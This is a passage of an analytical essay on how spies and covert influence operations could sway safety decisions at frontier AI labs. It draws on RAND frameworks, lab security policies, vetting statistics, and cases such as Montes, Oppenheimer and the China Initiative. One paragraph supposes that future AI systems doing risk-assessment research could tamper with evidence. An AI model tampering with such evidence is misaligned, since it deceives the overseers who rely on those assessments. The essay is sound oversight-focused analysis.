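RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. This grouping applies to a disgruntled employee acting alone, but if an intelligence service recruits or plants an employee, the lab faces a level 4 or 5 attacker.

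At level 4, RAND's main defence against planted employees is to divide research into compartments so that nobody can reach all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that finding such employees "remains difficult", and describe the clearances at level 5 as a more direct but still imperfect defence. Compartments limit how much a thief can take, but they protect much less against someone who wants to influence a decision, because that person may need access only to the compartment where colleagues are discussing it.

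Labs do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, and that a few might have started on level 4. If that is still roughly right, most labs do not yet have the protections RAND considers necessary against a determined intelligence service. Work on the top level has begun with data centres, which are the subject of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

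### The same methods with a different target

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods an attacker could use to get research secrets. The 2024 report listed 38, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive helped write the report. The six additions include questioning staff in seemingly innocent conversation, exploiting what former employees know, and hiding recording devices inside a building.

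Seven of the 44 methods work mainly through people: innocent-seeming questions, the use of former employees, bribery or willing cooperation, extortion, seduction, placing a candidate in a job, and financial or legal pressure on the whole organisation. The last can start with an investment that looks harmless until the investor uses it to demand access.

A sponsor who wanted to influence safety decisions could also use most of these methods, but RAND considers them only as ways to get information. Security specialists usually distinguish between confidentiality (keeping outsiders from learning information), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping it usable). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deal with confidentiality and consider the other two "only so far as they intersect with protecting confidentiality".

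An influence operation would mainly damage integrity. If its sponsor persuaded an evaluation team to drop a test that would have exposed a dangerous ability, the lab would have lost no secrets, so this would not count as an attack under RAND's framework.

Twenty experts provided the ratings behind the 2026 framework, either at a workshop in May 2025 or in their own time. They consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, the use of people to get secrets. The ratings are judgements about what attackers could do, supported by real cases where possible, and don't measure how often anyone tries.

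### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders who work for a state

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained a security standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). This standard is separate from RAND's level 3.

That version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" but treated "mitigating risks from sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" as out of scope. It also excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, for example through "insider compromise".

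Anthropic classified insiders as "basic" or "sophisticated" risks by their access to the systems that process model weights. Those who had access, or could request it for a limited time, were sophisticated risks, and all others were basic risks. An employee who designed the company's safety tests but never worked with the weights would therefore have been a basic risk, even if executives relied on her judgement.

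The exclusion had previously covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the list of changes attached to its policy, Anthropic explained why it had widened the exclusion. One danger that ASL-3 addressed was that many people might use an unguarded model to help make weapons. Anthropic thought these people were more likely to get past the safeguards on a released model than to steal its weights. Because few employees could steal the weights, it concluded that employees added little to the risk.

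That is a reasonable argument about theft if those few employees are hard to recruit. It does not address an employee who works for a foreign state and talks colleagues out of a safeguard. She would not need access to the weights, and the harm would not depend on how many other employees could steal them.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. In version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, the company promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The policy no longer lists which attackers Anthropic's security must stop, so it doesn't commit the company to stopping insiders who work for a state. The old exclusion appears only in the history of changes.

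Anthropic recommends more for the industry as a whole. It thinks that once AI can do the work of large research teams, developers should make sure that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" get little help from AI in causing a catastrophe. The controls would apply to everyone, including the chief executive. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations if its competitors do not. The recommendation is also about employees misusing a model, so it would not cover an employee who gives bad advice about whether to release the model.

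### Anthropic's plan to monitor everything

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes a more practical goal, which the company calls "eyes on everything". By January 1, 2027, Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development work. It would use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems.

One purpose of the plan is to ensure that nobody has manipulated a model's training. It therefore covers integrity as well as confidentiality, which makes it more relevant to influence operations than most of RAND's measures.

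In the earlier example of a hacking test that stops after an hour, good records would show who set the limit and when, and a reviewer could ask for a longer test. The records would help much less in revealing whether the designer had a hidden sponsor, because honest researchers often shorten expensive tests too. They would also leave out a conversation over lunch in which someone convinced the designer that a longer test was pointless.

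Anthropic has also worked on protecting the models themselves. Its *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company built a prototype that checks whether an AI system's output came from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that an attacker had secretly replaced or altered a model. The company also built trial versions of its systems under extreme security, mostly to measure how much the security would reduce productivity. Neither project is meant to protect the discussion about whether a model is safe.

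### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In October 2023, before Britain's AI safety summit, OpenAI said it was still spending money on cybersecurity and "insider threat safeguards" so that nobody could steal the weights of its private models, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. OpenAI did not say in that sentence whether the safeguards were meant to stop an employee backed by a state.

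Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, refers to RAND's levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version recommended security close to level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, close to level 4 for models that could automate it, and close to level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons. RAND does not expect a level 2 system to stop insiders, so the recommendation for weapons-related models was too low to stop even an employee acting alone. The recommendations dealt with security against theft and didn't cover the people who decide whether a model has reached one of these thresholds.

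### Closed rooms and internal-risk staff

Labs may do more in practice than their frameworks require. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into the labs' new security measures. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans.

OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. In August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency.

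At Meta, the Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval before they visit.

Separate work areas that require a pass make it harder to plant a recorder or overhear who disagrees with whom, but they do little about people who already have a pass. They could also keep out a senior colleague from another department who might have asked an awkward question about a test.

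Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. It told the Financial Times that it has strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. This work could help against influence operations because it covers people and their contacts as well as files. How much it helps depends on what the investigators look for, which Constantin's article does not describe. If they investigate an employee only after an unusual download, they will probably miss someone who gives sponsored advice in meetings.

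Some of these measures have been in preparation for years. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for several clearance levels, searches for hidden listening devices, fake model weights to attract thieves, and an insider-threat programme that would encourage staff to report risks. In its May 2025 policy, the company expected that meeting ASL-3 would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

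### What the government offers

In June 2026, President Trump made the main federal offer to help companies protect advanced AI, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until about October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These could include sharing threat intelligence, testing defences together, securing data centres, and "assisting with personnel vetting".

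Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* points out that companies can decline. The memorandum doesn't explain which employees the government would vet, what would count against them, or whether they could challenge the result.

Government help could still be valuable, because a lab has no intelligence service to warn it if a friendly consultant works for a foreign ministry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think labs might need government help to reach levels 4 and 5.

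But the government has its own interest in what labs decide. In the same memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to make sure that no company could disable or materially change an AI system without federal knowledge and approval if the armed forces depend on it. He also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with some exceptions. Officials who help a lab decide which employees to trust would work for a customer with strong views about how that lab should behave. There is no sign that officials have used vetting to favour employees who agree with them. A lab could reduce the risk of this by using the government's information but making the hiring decision itself.

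The government has been less consistent about enforcement. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force coordinated the Linwei Ding case before the Trump administration reportedly disbanded it. The strike force worked mainly on illegal exports and stolen technology, so its loss would matter more for stopping theft than for stopping influence operations.

At the House Intelligence Committee's hearing in July 2026, H.R. McMaster said that counterintelligence "has lagged way behind" and that counterterrorism work after September 11, 2001, had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place people in American companies. Defense One reported that the White House had told agencies to help protect American AI, but had not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one in its recent orders on quantum technology. The former officials at the hearing mostly discussed stolen technology,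 so even the framework they seemed to want might not have covered attempts to influence a lab's decisions.

### What vetting and monitoring can find

Vetting works best when it can look for something false or hidden, such as a borrowed identity, an invented job or an undeclared tie to a foreign company. It cannot reveal an approach that has not happened yet. An applicant who sincerely holds the opinions a sponsor wants to promote may also have nothing to hide.

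At level 3, RAND recommends software that learns how each employee normally uses the lab's systems and reports large changes. A sudden rise in downloads or a new way of accessing a restricted project would trigger an alert. An agent of influence could shift safety decisions without changing how she uses a computer.

The surveillance at level 4 might catch more. RAND suggests comparing building-entry logs, travel to risky places, unusual meetings, and the content of communications. It also suggests that staff with access to the most sensitive secrets report relationships that could expose them to conflicts of interest or coercion. These measures are aimed at contact between an employee and a sponsor, so they could work whether the sponsor wants files or a changed decision. They are much less likely to help if the employee thinks the sponsor's representative is just a friend from another research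 group.

Even a government with far stronger vetting than a lab's can miss an agent for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited because of her political views. She was already working for Cuba when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she became its leading Cuba analyst. She passed a polygraph in 1994. According to the FBI, she never took documents home but memorised what she read and typed it up later, so a search at the door would have found nothing.

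A colleague reported her in 1996 on a hunch that Cuban intelligence might be influencing her. A security officer interviewed her, got no admission and filed the report. The officer remembered it four years later, when he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, and the FBI arrested her in 2001. A hunch is poor evidence and could easily have been about an innocent person, but this one helped identify an agent whom the polygraph had missed.

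Montes is also relevant because her job was to advise the government. She helped write a 1998 Pentagon assessment that found Cuba posed little military threat to the United States. Some former officials later argued that she slanted it, while others replied that analysts elsewhere in the government had reached the same conclusion. Investigators could establish that she passed secrets to Cuba, but her guilty plea did not settle how much she changed American policy. A lab that discovered an agent among its evaluators would face the same uncertainty about the agent's influence on every report that person had worked on.

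### How much of this protects safety judgement

Safety judgement here means choosing tests, interpreting their results and deciding what to do. The table compares the protections RAND and Anthropic ask for around safety judgement with those they ask for around other things an attacker might want. It leaves out OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it can't show whether their internal rules do better.

| What needs protection | RAND on weights (2024) | RAND on research secrets (2026) | Anthropic (2026) |
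|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Five levels of defence against theft | A suitable level of weight security first | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Research secrets | Not the main subject | Five levels, with stricter compartments from level 2 upwards | Limits on who sees the most sensitive information |
| Code and training data | Mainly as a way to reach the weights | Code and data techniques against leaks; raw datasets excluded | Central records and checks for manipulated training, planned for January 2027 |
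| Safety judgement | No specific measures | No specific measures; some personnel rules may help | Internal feedback, reports to many staff, outside review in some cases |

The bottom row is nearly empty for RAND, but a few of its measures could incidentally protect safety judgement. Compulsory holidays are the most promising. RAND recommends them because a temporary replacement may notice that the usual person has been breaking the rules. Someone who took over a colleague's evaluations for two weeks might also ask why a test stopped after an hour. Whistleblower protection could help too, if employees who notice something odd know it is worth reporting.

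Anthropic's policy covers more of this row. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and whether it thinks their benefits justify the risk. Staff criticise the report before the chief executive and another senior official approve it, and they can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a model above a certain capability threshold and leaves out important information. These rules give more people a chance to catch a weak argument, whoever is behind it.

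Anthropic also requires the outside experts to be independent. Their organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who conduct the review cannot have a relative, partner or housemate there. These requirements guard against reviewers who would be too kind to the company. A general ban on conflicts of interest would presumably also exclude someone whom a rival was secretly paying to find fault, but the specific checks would not reveal the payment. The policy sets no similar requirements for the employees who draft the report.

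Anthropic comes closest to describing an attack on safety judgement when it discusses AI systems. It expects that AI may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments, and recommends that developers then consider carefully whether AI systems could have tampered with the evidence. A person who designs a test or summarises its results could also manipulate the evidence, so it would make sense to apply the same caution to human work, especially since people still make the final decision.

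When managers are responsible for safety decisions and the security team for protecting information, both could miss an employee who has a hidden sponsor but steals nothing. Managers may assume that everyone in the discussion is honest, while the security team may look only for stolen information. A security specialist could fairly defend this division because a security framework needs a definite thing to protect, and a lab can specify exactly who may copy its weight files but not who may change a colleague's mind.

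Stronger protection for secrets can also make safety judgement easier to influence. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share unredacted Risk Reports with all employees who had regular clearance. The policy now requires Anthropic to share them with at least 200 employees, because the company decided some information might need "greater internal compartmentalization". Other cleared staff receive a version with as few redactions as possible.

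Two hundred people can still catch many mistakes, but RAND's higher security levels would reduce access much further. At level 5, employees who handle the most sensitive secrets would work in only one compartment each. An evaluation specialist might then have three or four colleagues who could see her full results, which would make her almost as hard to contradict as Widman was at Crypto.

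## When suspicion falls on honest dissent and foreign-born staff

The colleague who reported Ana Montes had only a hunch, which turned out to be right. Most such hunches would be wrong, because agents are rare and a sincere critic can make the same arguments as an agent.

A lab that searches hard for agents of influence operations will suspect many innocent people, likely including employees who disagree with management and those who have family abroad.

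### What a screen would find

Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom are agents of influence. Its security team has a screen that flags 90% of agents and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. On average it will flag 4.5 agents (5 × 0.90) and about 250 innocent people (4,995 × 0.05). The chance that a flagged employee is an agent is

4.5 / (4.5 + 249.75) ≈ 1.8%

If the lab had no agents, the team would get a list of almost the same length. For half of the people on the list to be agents, the screen would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,100 innocent employees.

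Real screens may be much worse. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, did a similar calculation for polygraph tests on 10,000 hypothetical employees, ten of them spies. Even on generous assumptions about accuracy, a polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees.

A second test helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes. If the lab gave everyone on its list another test that was equally accurate and completely independent, about four agents and 12 innocent people would fail both, so one in four of the people who failed both would be an agent. But investigators judging loyalty tend to repeat each other's mistakes. If the first marks an employee down for having a brother in Shanghai and blunt opinions about management, the second will probably do the same.

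An employee's position on safety is very weak evidence that they are an agent. Suppose all five agents want to delay the lab's releases, and so do 20% of the honest staff. Then 999 of the 1,004 people arguing for delay are honest. An agent who knew that the lab distrusted dissenters could also agree with management on everything except the one decision that mattered to the sponsor.

### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

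J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In the winter of 1942–43, his friend Haakon Chevalier told him that an engineer named George Eltenton could pass technical information to Soviet scientists. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months before telling Army security officers about Eltenton. When he did, he hid Chevalier's name and invented a story about approaches to three other people.

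In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, Oppenheimer chaired a meeting of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee. All the members present opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. They doubted that the existing design would work and thought such a weapon could kill civilians on a scale that no military purpose justified. President Truman ordered the programme anyway.

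Four years later William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. He cited Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives, but also his efforts against the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance and included his opposition to the bomb among its charges.

The board that heard J. Robert Oppenheimer's case in 1954 found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his security clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about his future work for the government. The Atomic Energy Commission then voted four to one against him, a day before his clearance would have expired. Its majority relied on his character and associations and said it was not punishing his opinions.

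Oppenheimer had lied to security officers about a real attempt at espionage, and an unbiased official could have taken that seriously. But the commission had reviewed his file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance. By 1954 he had given unwelcome advice about the hydrogen bomb and made powerful enemies.

In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the process had been unfair and had broken the commission's own rules. She did not retry the case.

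The physicist Klaus Fuchs, one of the most damaging Soviet spies at Los Alamos, kept quiet about politics there and worked on early ideas for the hydrogen bomb. Security officers looking for opponents of the weapon would have passed over him.

### Soviet interest in the nuclear freeze

A foreign government can try to exploit a movement it did not create. In the early 1980s the American nuclear freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, wrote its founding proposal in 1980. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps a million, marched for disarmament in New York.

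The Soviet government had an interest in the freeze movement because a freeze would have stopped new American missiles from going to Europe. It worked through American communists and groups it funded, such as the World Peace Council. President Reagan said in October 1982 that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. A month later he said foreign agents had helped instigate the movement.

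The FBI looked into this, and the House Intelligence Committee published the bureau's report in March 1983. The FBI described real Soviet efforts to influence the movement, but did not believe the Soviets had achieved a dominant role in it or could "directly control or manipulate" it.

The FBI could judge only from the information it had, but it was the agency best placed to find Soviet control of the campaign, and its history with protest movements made it unlikely to excuse them. Moscow was trying to exploit the campaign, as Reagan said, but he was wrong to treat this as an explanation for it.

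The Chinese accounts that tried to spread complaints about American data centres raise a similar problem, because people whose electricity bills had gone up had their own reason to complain.

### What happened under the China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. The department soon also prosecuted university scientists for failing to tell American funding agencies about jobs or grants in China. Some of the best-known cases had very different outcomes.

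| Defendant | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun, Chinese intelligence officer | Trying to steal aircraft-engine secrets | Guilty in 2021; sentence of 20 years |
| Shannon You, industrial chemist | Stealing formulas for drink-can coatings | Guilty of economic espionage in 2021 |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard chemist | Lying about a Chinese talent programme and hiding income from China | Guilty in 2021; two days in jail, then home confinement |
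| Anming Hu, engineer at the University of Tennessee | Hiding a Chinese university post from NASA | Hung jury, then acquittal by the judge in 2021 |
| Gang Chen, engineer at MIT | Hiding Chinese ties in a grant application | Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2022 |
| Franklin Tao, chemist at the University of Kansas | Hiding a Chinese university post | Guilty on four counts in 2022; judges later threw out all four |

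Hu's trial was especially embarrassing for the government because an FBI agent admitted in court that he had used false information to put Hu on the federal no-fly list.

In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* published a database of 77 cases it had linked to the US Justice Department's China Initiative. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. The conviction rate is low partly because some defendants live in China and will probably never stand trial.

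The initiative's defenders had a serious argument. Xu worked for China's Ministry of State Security, and the Ding case later showed that the threat extended to AI. Andrew Lelling, the federal prosecutor in Massachusetts who charged Lieber and Chen, argued in 2020 that a Chinese government campaign would naturally involve many people of Chinese descent, just as a French one would involve French people. Prosecutors also pointed out that scientists who lie on federal forms break the law even if they pass no secrets to anyone.

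Although that argument explains why investigators might look at people with ties to China, it does not excuse weak cases against them. By December 2021, Lelling himself was calling for the department to shut down parts of the programme because they were needlessly discouraging scientific collaboration.

The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no sign that bias had driven the prosecutions, but he conceded that grouping the cases under one name had created a "harmful perception" that the department treated people with ties to China differently. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar programme, but it did not become law.

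The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, and published the results in *PNAS* in 2023. Of all respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those with experience of federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. Yet 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

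An organisation that advocates for Asian American scholars distributed the survey, so the respondents were not a random sample, and frightened people may have been more likely to answer. It also came during a wave of anti-Asian violence in the pandemic, so the initiative was not the only source of fear. Even if the true figures were half as large, thousands of scientists who had done nothing wrong would have been changing their plans.

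### Foreign-born staff at AI labs

Frontier labs don't usually publish how many of their researchers were born abroad. The best substitute comes from MacroPolo, a research group that tracked researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference. In 2022, 38% of roughly the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions had done their undergraduate degrees in China, and 37% in the United States. These figures are several years old and include universities, and people don't always earn their first degree in the country where they were born. But they suggest that American labs would struggle to manage without foreign-born staff.

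These researchers have also tended to stay in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working there in 2019 and found that 87 remained in 2025.

The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room, set off an argument about foreign-born employees. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) reported in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that he had studied at MIT, worked at Meta, obtained a green card and lived in the United States for more than a decade. They also reported that in April Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, had called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster route to citizenship for them.

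The government had not said whether Alfozan was acting alone, according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). Within days, the conservative website Hot Air generalised from his case to other foreign staff in Sexton (2026), *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?*, though nobody has published a reliable answer to that question.

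Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a widely read warning in September, said he was 90% sure that both OpenAI and Anthropic contained Chinese spies, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported. This is one former insider's estimate, and he may well be right, but it is very weak evidence that any particular employee is a spy. If a lab of 5,000 has a 90% chance of containing at least one spy, and everyone is equally likely to be one, each employee's chance is only about 1 in 2,200.

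Some employees may be more likely than others to be agents. Katherine Herbig's study for the Defense Department found that Americans who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised citizens and to have foreign ties. Suppose that 2,000 of the lab's 5,000 employees were born abroad and that each is four times as likely to be an agent as a US-born colleague. This ratio is invented and probably favours the case for screening by birthplace.

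On average, 3.6 of the five agents would then be foreign-born. If the lab screened only foreign-born staff, it would flag about three agents and 100 innocent people. The chance that a flagged employee was an agent would rise from 1.8% to 3.2%, so the narrower screen would be more efficient. But the lab would never screen the other 1.4 agents, and all the false suspicion would fall on foreign-born employees. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who did some of the worst damage in the history of American intelligence, were both born in the United States.

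Suspicion can also drive away people a lab wants to keep. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, although Anthropic had not accused him of anything. He wrote that about 40% of his reason for leaving was the company's statements about China, which it had called an adversarial nation. He added that he thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with that description.

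### When a government threatens someone's family

Still, foreign pressure on employees is real. In 2017 Chinese officials arranged for the elderly father of Xu Jin, a former official living in New Jersey, to travel to the United States and press his son to return to China. Someone later left a note at Xu's house saying that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and served ten years in prison. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over the campaign. Saudi Arabia imprisoned two adult children of Saad Aljabri, a former intelligence official who had fled to Canada, and the family says it did so to force him to come home.

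There is no public case of a government threatening the relatives of someone at a frontier lab to change a safety decision. But Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with intelligence work, so a researcher whose parents live in China has reason to worry. She is a possible victim, and if her lab refuses to discuss the danger for fear of seeming prejudiced, she has to deal with it alone.

A lab doesn't help a foreign-born employee by treating her as a suspect. If she thinks she will lose a project or her job for mentioning that her parents received a strange call, she has good reason to keep it to herself, and her silence makes her easier to blackmail.

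In 2017 the spy Xu Yanjun used a false name to cultivate an engineer at GE Aviation, who had accepted an invitation to lecture in China. When the FBI approached the company and the engineer, both cooperated, and the engineer helped draw Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. The engineer's ties to China had made him a target, but they also put him in a position to help catch Xu.

Lab employees now have more people they could report such things to. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reported that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work so far in 2026, up from 14 the year before. Whether those hires make foreign-born staff feel safer or more closely watched probably depends on what happens to the first few people who come forward.

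### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Woo and Palazzolo reported in the technology publication The Information that the company had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. They also reported that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman.

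Aschenbrenner gave his own account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or research secrets. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He said this angered the company's leaders and led to an official warning. He also said someone in human resources told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about espionage by China's Communist Party.

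The alleged leak involved a different document. Aschenbrenner said he had shared some ideas about safety and security with three outside researchers, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster, and that colleagues did this all the time. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the company had already made such plans public.

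He said that before he was fired, a lawyer asked him about his views on AI progress and on government involvement, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* notes that he was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return. He said OpenAI told him that it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the earlier warning over the memo.

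OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). NDTV reports that the company also denied dismissing him for taking his concerns to the board.

Aschenbrenner and Bourgeois disagree on when the incident happened. Aschenbrenner said it came a few weeks after he wrote the memo, while he was working at OpenAI. In a statement quoted by CryptoSlate, Bourgeois said the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it "before [Aschenbrenner] joined the company". They may have been talking about two different breaches.

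Outsiders can't settle who is right. OpenAI was entitled to protect confidential documents, and Aschenbrenner admitted that he had not always been diplomatic. He has since built a hedge fund around his predictions about AI (Fortune, 2025), so he now has a financial stake in them. But he turned down nearly $1 million in equity rather than sign the agreement that came with it, which suggests he cared about being able to speak.

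If his account is accurate, the lawyer's questions are troubling because many had nothing to do with a leaked document. Asking employees whether they are loyal to the company would also be a poor way to find an agent, who would simply say yes. Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI #8*, called it "totally absurd" to describe the memo as racist or unconstructive. That seems right about a memo on protecting model weights, though whoever made the criticism may have been thinking of Chinese colleagues who would fall under suspicion. A company can take that concern seriously and still fix its security.

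### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A whole company's criticism can also be mistaken for disloyalty. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

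Anthropic sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. Judge Rita Lin wrote that the law was "directed at covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". That distinction is much like the one between an influence operation and open disagreement.

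The government's whole written case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it has no access to the models once the military is using them. The government then dropped that claim and argued that the company might tamper with a future model. Lin concluded that the only factor unique to Anthropic was a lack of "trust" based on the company's criticism of the Pentagon.

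Anthropic's foreign-born staff do not appear in her summary of the government's case. In its brief for a parallel case in Washington, Anthropic (2026) likewise described the memo as focused on the company's usage restrictions. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had vetted the company for 18 months before granting it Top Secret clearances. The open dispute seems to have been about the company's views. Government lawyers argued in May that its "ideological" views made it unreliable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

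The government has done better in the parallel case, over a designation under a different law. In April the appeals court refused to suspend that designation, in a decision quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September the court upheld it by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

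A government can reasonably decline to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes, as Lin acknowledged. Calling the company a potential saboteur is different because it also warns everyone else in the industry. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would chill "professional debate" about the risks of AI.

Lin also found that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about access if anyone had shown it the memo first. Similarly, an employee whom a lab secretly suspects may have an innocent explanation for a payment from abroad, but she can't give it until someone asks her about the payment.

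### The evidence against AI's critics

People who call for slower AI development are often accused of helping someone else. Trump inferred this from the call for a slowdown itself. Hegseth objected to Anthropic's beliefs, accusing the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism.

Other accusers point to commercial motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it wanted rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Anthropic does lobby for regulation and might benefit from it, but it lobbies openly under its own name.

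OpenAI went further in 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who owns a rival lab. It wanted to know whether Musk was behind the nonprofits that had criticised it, so it subpoenaed several of them, including the Midas Project and Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the timing of their opposition raised fair questions about who was funding it.

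Those questions were relevant, since money or instructions from Musk would have been evidence of a covert campaign. Both groups denied that he funded them, and OpenAI did not publish evidence that he did. But Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the company had also demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill, which had little to do with Musk.

A large company can afford such a search much more easily than a nonprofit with a few employees can afford to respond. The subpoenas also worried people inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so.

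## Decision procedures that resist covert influence

OpenAI used subpoenas to try to learn who was behind its critics. A lab can also make decisions in a way that gives one or two dishonest people little chance of changing them, without having to answer that question. These procedures apply to everybody, so they don't single anyone out for suspicion, and most of them would catch honest mistakes too. Nobody has tested them against a real influence operation on a lab. The case for them rests on arithmetic and on how the labs' own procedures have worked so far.

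### Thresholds written before the results

If a lab waits for a test score before deciding what score would be dangerous, anyone who wants a release can argue for a slightly higher bar. A threshold written in advance removes that opportunity. When OpenAI concluded in September that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a rule that was already public required stronger safeguards. An employee who wanted to avoid them would have had to dispute the evidence.

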